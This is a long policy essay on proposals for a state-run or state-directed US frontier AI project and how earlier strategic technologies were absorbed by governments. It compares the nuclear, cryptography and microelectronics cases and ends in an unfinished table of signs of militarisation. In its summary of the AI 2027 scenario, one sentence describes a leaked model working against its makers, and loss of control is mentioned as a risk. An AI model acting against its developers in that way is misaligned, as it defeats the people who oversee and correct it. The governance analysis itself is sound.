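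CSIS warns that these partnerships give foreign hackers more ways in. The classified weapons networks are cut off from outside connections, but the unclassified research systems around them are less restricted. If a spy broke into one of those systems to steal an AI company's methods, American officials might think the spy was preparing to attack the nuclear arsenal and retaliate accordingly. That prospect could deter some thieves, but it could also turn a commercial theft into a crisis between nuclear powers. CSIS wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.

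President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the laboratories' computers and federal scientific data in one platform for training scientific models. The next month the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These agreements to collaborate involve companies in the mission, but they do not move a lab's main research, or its next frontier model, onto a government computer. The Hamiltonian Journal's complaint that the mission has no mechanism for bringing in industry at scale is therefore fairer as a comment on the size of companies' role than as a claim that they have none.

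Training a frontier model from the start in a classified facility would require such a move. The government would need a secure data centre as large as commercial ones, and the lab would need enough cleared researchers to run the work, which the citizenship rule makes difficult. A single national project would go much further than anything the labs now do.

Training a model in a secure building would not by itself make it secret. A lab that rented space in a federal data centre, paid for the training and used its own data could still own an unclassified model and sell it freely. But if the government paid for the work or supplied classified data, officials could keep the weights and decide what the lab's cleared researchers were allowed to tell their chief executive.

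## Proposals for a state-run or state-directed AI project

Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have argued that the US government should direct the development of the most capable AI, or predicted that it will. Most have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

### The case for a national project

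In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) described his account as the "single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade. He thought companies might build AGI around 2027, and that whoever led in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage.

In a chapter called *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought companies could fix much of this themselves, since trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he expected China to make AI its top espionage target, and believed that labs could resist that only with help from a government, which can vet people intensively, imprison those who leak secrets and draw on the NSA's experience. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash programme by the labs,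 China could probably steal the weights if that were its first priority. Getting the probability below ten per cent would require "more or less, a government project".

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would work in the secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, and the models would run in isolated data centres guarded like military bases. Staff would accept constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner expected officials to demand a crackdown eventually, even if they waited until superintelligence was close. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists the political steps involved, including a voluntary merger of the labs, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies.

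*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this forecast is self-fulfilling, because officials who believe a national contest is coming will help bring it about. The forecast could still be true, but if the US government started such a project after officials read Aschenbrenner, that would be only weak evidence that his reasoning about security was right.

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give their suppliers top priority under the defence-production rules. The companies would still do the work, so the proposal is closer to a very large procurement programme than to Los Alamos. The Commission's reason was competition with China, so the programme would not have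 to wait for a crisis.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Gladstone AI report that Arnold used to argue for stricter state control, examines how a national project might be set up and secured. It accepts the strongest form of the premise about espionage, that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party). Even so, the report, which followed twelve months of work on the question, warns that a national project would not be easy to establish or protect.

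### Control that grows around private labs

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, predict soft nationalization instead. They expect the government to tighten its control each time a new security concern arises, and to take ownership only as a last resort. They do not recommend this. They doubt a takeover mostly for practical reasons. Frontier AI involves more than a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of people, and at companies such as Google the lab is hard to separate from the rest of the business. Officials can also get most of what they want through less drastic measures.

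Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. For oversight, for example, the government could begin by collecting regular data on a lab's operations, then inspect the lab, and finally station staff there permanently. It could also start by placing advisers with the lab's leaders, then join a management committee, take board seats, and finally approve the choice of executives. The company would keep making decisions throughout, but within narrower limits.

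In 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how this might happen. The group offered it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In the scenario, an invented company, OpenBrain, starts with Defense Department contracts. After China steals one of its models, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Then someone leaks evidence that a newer model is working against its makers, and the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an oversight committee that includes both officials and company leaders. In one of the two endings, the President uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the rival labs' computing power to OpenBrain.

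The Cairo Review also makes a prediction. It thinks four kinds of event could push Washington from testing and conditional permission towards classified development, or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in cyberattack or autonomous research.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, and demand assured access and the right to override the supplier.
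- China makes a breakthrough, or appears to have combined frontier models with its military in a threatening way.

Even then, it expects the labs to remain privately owned and to resemble defence contractors, with the government taking them over only in a crisis. It treats a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", as a sign of contingency planning.

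### Designs for a single project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make centralisation less dangerous if it happens, without predicting or recommending it. She considers whether the President might use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the necessary computing power, though experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Under her proposals, Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which US agencies use to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

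*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends a partnership of companies and allied governments instead of a purely American project. The partnership would begin with a pilot, attract more investment if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects at shared, heavily secured sites. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. The paper says this process could take years or decades, so it would help little if AGI arrived on Aschenbrenner's timetable.

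Barnett and Scher (2025) warn against a national project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. They credit the project with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Like Aschenbrenner, they consider today's light regulation unstable, because governments will want more control as AI gains strategic importance.

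| Proposal | Predicted or recommended | Trigger | Legal route | Who decides | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Both | Officials find lab security intolerable | Merger of labs, money from Congress | Government, working with the labs | Secure rooms and isolated data centres |
| The Commission's programme | Recommended | Competition with China | Act of Congress, long contracts | Companies, on government terms | Companies' sites |
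| Soft nationalization | Predicted | Repeated security concerns | Many powers, used as needed | Companies, within narrowing limits | Companies' sites |
| *AI 2027* | Predicted | Theft, then a leak about a dangerous model | Expanded contract; Defense Production Act in one ending | Joint committee | The leading company's sites |
| Centralised project with safety features | Neither | The author assumes one begins | Defense Production Act, Congress | Expert board and the executive | One government project |
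| Allied partnership | Recommended | Rising cost and risk | Agreements among allies, access to chips | Governments and companies | Shared secure sites |

### Whether security requires state direction

Aschenbrenner argues that a lab needs its government's help against a determined foreign state. The SL5 Standard shows that most of that help does not require officials to choose what the lab trains. His strongest evidence for a government project is one unnamed expert's estimate.

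Like IFP, he argues that competition discourages labs from protecting themselves, although the country would gain if they all accepted a 10 per cent slowdown for better security. That is a sound argument for a common rule, but a common rule does not require a single project. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests such a rule, which would make companies secure their model weights against theft before they trained more powerful models.

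A lab that depended on the government for protection might still find it hard to resist government direction. But better security would not require the government to direct the lab, so officials who did so would be taking advantage of its dependence.

### Whether the researchers would stay

A government that takes over a lab gets its computers and model weights immediately, but it needs the researchers to build the next model. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could lose its best people, work more slowly and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. The argument is about China, but it applies at least as well to the United States, where researchers can easily change employers. Even if the US government used the Defense Production Act to direct a lab, it could not use the act to make employees stay.

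A project could lose people who disliked working in windowless rooms or giving up the right to publish, as well as the foreign researchers whom a clearance requirement would exclude. The government could offer higher pay or appeal to patriotism. A project large enough to control most of the country's advanced chips would have a stronger attraction, because researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models would have few other places to go. Some would still retire or leave for other countries. If the government took over in an emergency, most of the staff might stay for a while because they would share the sense of danger. If it intended the project to last for years, it would have to persuade them to accept the restrictions after the emergency had passed.

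### Private money and public stakes

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of US national income in their most expensive year. The New Atlantis puts the equivalent today at roughly $100 billion, about what investors had committed each year to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, an average of about $52 billion a year, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $81.3 billion on 18 November 2026, according to Day (2026) in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*.

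Private investors fund the frontier labs, so the labs don't need state money, which weakens the comparison with wartime physics. Private money also makes a takeover more expensive, because the Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes, and Anthropic sought a valuation near $2 trillion. But it doesn't answer the security argument for state control, because investors can pay for guards and chips but can't give a company the NSA's legal powers. Common Dreams adds that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's commitments are reportedly non-cancellable, which gives the company a strong incentive never to pause. Someone who wants state control on safety grounds could therefore see private capital as part of the problem.

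The government might also buy part of a lab. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat. When TIME asked President Trump about taking similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has been seeking. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

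A government stake modeled on the one in Intel would entitle the public to a share of the profits without letting officials direct research. It could even discourage strict oversight, since delaying a dangerous model would reduce the value of the government's shares. Critics have mainly raised other objections. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy, and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the idea as the latest in a long series of calls to manage new technologies centrally. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should own the companies outright because oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. His argument therefore does not depend on the risk that someone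 will steal the model weights.

### State steering in China and state investment in Britain

China has less need to seize its labs because it can already steer them. The Cairo Review describes a system in which state-owned enterprises invest in computing, officials set standards and direct purchases, and private labs keep enough freedom to compete. It finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs supply the Pentagon and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA.

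It predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a war or sanctions threatened China's supply of computing power. An American breakthrough or the movement of Chinese labs to foreign data centres could also prompt them. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences and compulsory access. According to The Cairo Review, China risks gradually over-controlling its labs, while America risks intervening hastily after a crisis.

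Britain's problem is that it depends on models that other countries control. In June 2026 the London company Cosine announced partners for Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK among those that signed memoranda to help design it, along with banks and telecoms firms. Cosine plans to train it from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, using time the government awarded. Customers will be able to run it on their own systems. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* says defence organisations are among the intended users, but the planned uses also include legal documents and healthcare administration. Cosine announced the partners four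 days before Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, so the cut-off did not prompt the plan, though it illustrated the worry behind it.

"Frontier" is Cosine's own description and seems overstated. Britain's Sovereign AI unit has £500 million for all the companies it supports. Each start-up can receive up to a million hours of chip time, enough to run a thousand chips for about six weeks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. In September Cosine and other companies asked for at least £20 billion over five years, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. Cosine wanted Lumen Sovereign ready for use by the end of 2026, but in late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as "being developed".

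The British government acts as an investor and an early customer. In November the Sovereign AI fund and a national-security fund invested in Agon, which builds a virtual battlefield for training defence AI. On 2 December the government announced the first two contracts of a £180 million purchasing scheme. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that they are worth £3.1 million and £2 million. The companies keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. This industrial policy has a military purpose and gives officials influence over what small companies build for them, but no general power over what those companies train.

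### The forecasts in December 2026

In May 2026, Dubach judged that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but that most of his political prescriptions had not been followed. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls on chips. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. The measures that followed, from the June executive order to the Super Intelligence Force, brought officials closer to the labs but did not merge the labs. The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to the Commission's programme, but it isn't a race to AGI.

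Soft nationalization describes these events better. The government gained early access to models, restricted one lab's customers and offered to help vet staff, all without buying a company. It used few of the severe measures, and no official sits on a lab's management committee or approves its executives. But the theory is hard to refute, because almost any new control counts in its favour. It also implies that government control increases more steadily than it has in the United States. Trump revoked President Biden's mandatory reporting rules in January 2025, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

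*AI 2027* correctly predicted the contracts, though they came more than a year earlier than in the scenario. The scenario sets the theft and the joint committee in 2027, so it is too soon to judge those predictions. Mythos was an early version of the first of the Cairo Review's four triggers. Military dependence has proved weaker than it looked, since the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in little more than six months.

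A project that needed money from Congress would now have to get it from a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Wiblin expects a strong AI law to remain difficult to pass, because Trump opposes binding rules and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Trump could still invoke the Defense Production Act without a new law, but he could not use it to appropriate money for a national project.

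## How states absorbed earlier civilian research fields, and where they failed

People who want a national AI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, in which the US government took over a young civilian science and built the atomic bomb. In the 1970s the government also tried to keep new research in cryptography, the science of codes, from becoming public, but largely failed. In microelectronics, it began as the only customer for the newest chips and ended as a minor one. Three American cases cannot prove a rule, but their different outcomes help show which conditions matter.

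### Nuclear physics becomes a state programme

At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, heard the news in January 1939 and thought of a chain reaction. If an atom split by a neutron releases more than one neutron, those can split other atoms. By March, American and French experiments had shown that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. If every neutron split another atom, about 80 doublings would split half a kilogram of uranium.

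Physicists were the first to try to keep fission research secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results, while Enrico Fermi thought they should publish. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French team, refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth thinks he refused because of a letter in an American journal that had been sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, though a few held papers back.

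MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a historical study of Szilard's campaign, concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That probably overstates the paper's effect, since several teams made the same measurement within weeks and others could have repeated it. The study also finds that Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

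Secrecy worked better once scientists had a committee to organise it. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals, and later that year censorship of fission research became fairly complete, though it was still voluntary. During the war TIME reported that so little new research was free of secrets that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

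The government moved more slowly than the physicists. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up an advisory committee, but MIRI finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Columbia University got a $40,000 contract for Fermi and Szilard's work, and in November 1940 Szilard joined its payroll at $4,000 a year, a salary kept low in case the research came to nothing. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and in December the United States entered the war. The next month the project's leaders decided to centralise the physics in Chicago. The Army took charge later in 1942, turning a civilian field into a military programme in less than four years, and moved many of the scientists to guarded sites such as Los Alamos.

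### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, Congress kept the secrecy but took control away from the Army. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the field under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, describes the Act as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

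The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information on the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Such information is secret as soon as someone produces it, whereas other information is open until an official classifies it. Under the section on *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, Restricted Data is declassified only when the Commission decides that publication would not pose an "undue risk". The definition applies regardless of who did the work, so a physicist with private money and no clearance could create a secret by writing down an idea.

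The government tried to enforce this rule against the press in 1979, when it obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether a private citizen's idea can be secret from the moment it is conceived.

The state only partly absorbed even this field. The 1946 Act listed free competition and support for private research among its aims, and the Commission's policy was to publish non-critical information. Most physicists went back to open universities and journals. The state kept control of the weapons, the fissionable material and the knowledge most closely related to them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred it from sharing Restricted Data with other countries until enforceable international safeguards existed, except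 where the Act authorised it.

### The attempt to contain cryptography

Governments dominated modern cryptography until the mid-twentieth century. A declassified internal NSA history traces the change to a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, which made the subject an academic discipline. Commercial interest followed in 1971, when Lloyds Bank asked IBM to secure cash-dispenser transactions.

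In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the predecessor of NIST, asked industry for a cipher that federal agencies and businesses could share. The NSA gave an IBM engineer a clearance and worked with him on the company's design. An attacker can break such a cipher by trying every possible key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made the search about 65,000 times easier. The NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits, which made it 256 times easier. Two years after the standard took effect, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly denied that the agency had weakened the cipher.

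By then researchers outside government had made a much larger advance. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a private key, which unlocks the message. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. They offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

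In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work without permission might break arms export laws. Inman said that the agency had not tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA's history gives broadly the same account, but adds that Meyer had already promoted the idea inside the agency, which "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

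Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he could still go to jail. Hellman presented his students' papers at the conference in October, and nobody was prosecuted. He spoke for the students, who stood beside him on stage, because a professor could survive a long court case more easily than a doctoral student could.

The government had stronger legal authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret. In the spring of 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The order did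 not specify how long it would last, why the Patent Office had issued it or whether Davida could appeal.

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order in April. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes their invention as an add-on that scrambled speech on citizens' band and marine radios. Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an agency article in which Inman says he chose to "err on the side of national security". Both orders caused an outcry. The government withdrew Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October.

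Inman also had his lawyers draft a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board, which could have barred people from spreading sensitive material for up to five years. Violators could have faced up to five years in prison. The bill resembled the atomic energy law. The NSA's history calls it "basically dead on arrival". After Watergate, Congress and President Carter were suspicious of intelligence agencies and wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade. Carter had also made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting sensitive information outside national defence, so the NSA had a rival within the government.

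### Voluntary review and its limits

Inman had no law to rely on, so he negotiated. A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system. Authors could send a paper to the agency when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would explain its objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could still ignore the advice. Davida was the group's only dissenter, partly because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

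By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers, found a security problem in two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past it, as RSA already had. The review system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

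The June 2026 executive order's voluntary review scheme for unreleased AI models has no appeal committee like the cryptographers'. In other respects, AI models may suit this kind of review better than most science does. Wallerstein thought such review worked for cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the reviewing agency understood the subject. AI researchers publish far too many papers to review this way, but the leading labs release only a few frontier models each year.

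The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, that publishing the results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that the two men approach the NSA about funding. The Foundation funded both anyway, but asked Adleman to wait up to 60 days before publishing any result that might need classification, while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. The NSA had missed its chance to oppose the earlier Foundation grant that led to RSA, because Rivest's proposal was too general for the agency's reviewers to see the threat.

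The NSA kept its influence over cryptographic standards, started its own grants and could still rely on export controls, but it could not stop knowledge of cryptography from spreading. By March 1994, a study had found 1,952 cryptographic products from 33 countries.

Both sides later had second thoughts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared. Given the choice again, he said, he would want to know how soon strong encryption could protect American companies, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. The secrecy he had wanted to protect national security might have damaged it. Hellman regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of asking what was right.

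### The 1985 directive on open research

The cryptography dispute was part of a wider argument about whether American universities were giving away technology to the Soviet Union. In a 1982 study sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of US technology, but that open university research had contributed little.

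President Reagan adopted much of that reasoning in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189. It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it rather than restrict it informally, and agencies must consider whether to classify a project before they fund it.

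The directive allows restrictions provided in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out a loophole at the time. COGR, an association of research universities, later noted that the directive was still in force but that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's export rules. A Defense Department memorandum, included in the AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, shows that officials still treated the policy as binding on defence contracts.

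NSDD-189 gives frontier labs very little protection. It concerns federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university group studying AI on a federal grant could invoke it, but OpenAI could not do so for a training method that it paid for and keeps from competitors. OpenAI would have to rely on the First Amendment and on the rule that the government can classify only information it owns, controls or produced.

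### Microelectronics outgrows the military

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 without government money. It feared that the military would classify the device, so it told the armed forces only a week before the public announcement. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, also without government funding, demonstrated the first integrated circuit, which combines several electronic components in one piece of material. Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon found a way to mass-produce these circuits.

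Private customers doubted the new integrated circuits, and IBM chose not to use them in its next family of computers. But NASA picked them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force followed with the Minuteman II missile. Both needed small, reliable electronics and could pay high prices. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms shipped, about $4 million worth. By 1968 it was buying $115 million worth, but that was only 37 per cent of the market.

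The government paid for products and some research, but the semiconductor companies kept the business. Noyce estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of early government money had led to about $100 million of research and development. Officials also wanted a second supplier for important components, which spread know-how among competing firms. As prices fell, computer makers and then manufacturers of calculators and cars bought far more chips than the armed forces did. The military and aerospace share of US semiconductor sales fell from half in 1960 to 10 per cent in 1979.

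The Pentagon wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers that would make the same model for decades, but manufacturers preferred larger and simpler markets. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It expected the programme to cost about $200 million, but had spent nearly $1 billion by 1988.

The programme came with export controls, limits on publication and the possibility of classification. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to take part, citing the security restrictions. The companies that joined invested about $300 million of their own money and complained that the rules kept them from selling what they had learned. They eventually drafted their own regulations for commercial use and sent them to the Pentagon. The first generation of chips worked, but by 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving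 them. Intel, meanwhile, was about to launch a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

### Conditions that separate the outcomes

| | Nuclear weapons, 1940s | Cryptography, 1970s | Microelectronics, from 1960 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government as buyer | The only one | The main one at first | The only one for integrated circuits in 1962, later minor | Minor |
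| Scarce material | Uranium and plutonium | None | Specialised factories | Advanced chips and electricity, mainly for training |
| Centres of expertise | A few groups in several countries | A few dozen researchers, many at universities | Many competing firms | A few US labs, with rivals in China |
| Commercial demand | Almost none | Small, then very large | Very large | Very large |
| Political setting | World war | Distrust after Watergate | Cold War | Rivalry with China |
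| Result | State control of weapons and materials | Open research, controlled exports | Civilian industry, controlled exports | Undecided |

A government could be a field's only buyer and still not absorb it. The US government bought all the integrated circuits made in 1962 but did not take over the firms that made them. Inman recalled that governments and drug dealers were almost the only customers for encryption in the 1970s, yet the NSA could not control the research. A government has less influence when it is a minor buyer, because companies can refuse its terms, as Intel did. The Pentagon is a minor buyer for the AI labs, which spend far more on computing than their Pentagon contracts are worth.

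The state kept control longer when a field depended on scarce material. A nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, so controlling those materials made up for leaks in the physics. The 1946 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of the country's fissionable material, and private companies could not own any until 1964. RSA encryption needed only an ordinary computer, so officials could only try to keep the idea secret.

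A government could control who trains the largest AI models more easily than it could control what others learn from them. Training these models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which a government can count, license or guard, while finished models and the methods behind them are harder to contain. But private companies own the chips and use them for many ordinary purposes, so a government monopoly on them would disrupt much more of the economy than the uranium monopoly did.

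A field with few centres is easier to supervise. Officials can summon the heads of the leading American AI labs to one room, as President Trump did when they signed the White House accord. But a small field can escape supervision if its members are backed by independent institutions, as the cryptographers were. Centres abroad also weaken the case for secrecy at home. Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 was enough to undo an agreement among physicists, and today Chinese labs release capable models that anyone can download. Classifying American methods would not withdraw those models, though it might preserve a lead in the most advanced work.

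Commercial demand explains the end of the cryptography dispute better than its start. The NSA lost its main battles in 1977 and 1978, before the market was large, because universities defended their staff and Congress would not act. Growing demand for encryption then made those losses irreversible. Frontier AI already has such demand. Businesses have built the models into their daily work and investors have paid for the data centres, so a government takeover would meet resistance that the 1942 takeover of uranium research did not.

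In one respect, though, frontier AI would be easier to absorb than nuclear physics was, because the labs already keep many of their best methods secret from competitors. Szilard had to persuade colleagues to give up publishing. Hellman won public support because the government seemed to be threatening a professor with prison for presenting a paper. But if officials restricted a method that a lab never meant to publish, few outsiders would know, and the lab might welcome the protection.

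War may matter more than any of these conditions. Physicists who had resisted secrecy in 1939 accepted living and working behind fences a few years later because they feared a German bomb. A war with China or a catastrophe that people blamed on an AI model could make the labs and the public accept measures they would now resist. Without such an emergency, the conditions favour absorbing particular models and uses, such as military versions trained on classified data, more than absorbing whole companies.

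### Whether every strategic technology ends under state control

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that every dual-use technology that materially changes the power of states has come under government authority "in national security applications", and that AI is following the same path. His precedents include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. He wrote the paper in March, shortly after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

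The argument depends mostly on those last four words. Grogan says he means control over strategic applications, not ownership of the underlying physics or mathematics. In that sense the claim is nearly always true, even of ordinary technology such as lorries, because a government decides what its own armed forces and intelligence agencies may use. But this does not mean that the government controls the companies that make the technology, or that civilians lose access to it.

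The stronger claim, that states end up controlling the technology itself, does not fit his own examples. He says that cryptography faced government controls before it "distributed beyond regulatory reach", which means the government lost control of it. He points out that the US government runs classified networks separate from the internet, but these give officials their own secure system while billions of people use the public one. He also says that the government controlled nuclear technology from its inception, but the field was civilian for several years, and physicists debated whether to publish before the Army was involved.

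The claim is also hard to test because it covers only technologies that materially changed the power of states. Microelectronics did so, since missiles and aircraft depend on chips, yet by the 1980s the Pentagon was struggling to get manufacturers to make what it wanted. Defenders of the claim can reply that the government still licensed chip exports, but if an export licence is enough to count as state control, the claim applies to many ordinary industries and cannot be used to predict whether AI labs will end up like Los Alamos or like Intel.

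Grogan more plausibly predicts a lasting split between commercial AI and a classified track with its own data and rules. Cryptography split in a similar way, with the NSA continuing its secret work after public research had spread. A classified track can grow while the civilian companies stay independent, and it can draw on everything they publish or sell. How much it could achieve would depend on whether it had enough chips and researchers of its own.

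## How to tell when a lab has become a military site

A government can take control of how a lab is run without buying it, so ownership is a weak sign of whether the lab has become a military site. The table below lists eleven more useful signs, which cover who decides what the lab trains and releases, who may work there, how its buildings are run, what its researchers may publish and who pays for the work. Most of the thresholds for these signs concern the lab's main model, meaning the most capable one it is training or selling, because a lab can have a secret military team while everyone else carries on as before. The thresholds are judgements, and no agency has adopted them.

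| Group | Observable sign | Threshold | Public source | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Officials stop or delay a release | Every release of the main model needs their approval | Agency orders, company statements | Partly: they stopped two Anthropic models for 18 days, but there is no standing rule |
| Decisions | Officials order or forbid a training run | The lab cannot refuse | Lawsuits, released contracts | None known; a secret order is possible |
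| People | Technical staff hold clearances | Half of those working on the main model | Job advertisements, court records | Cannot be known |
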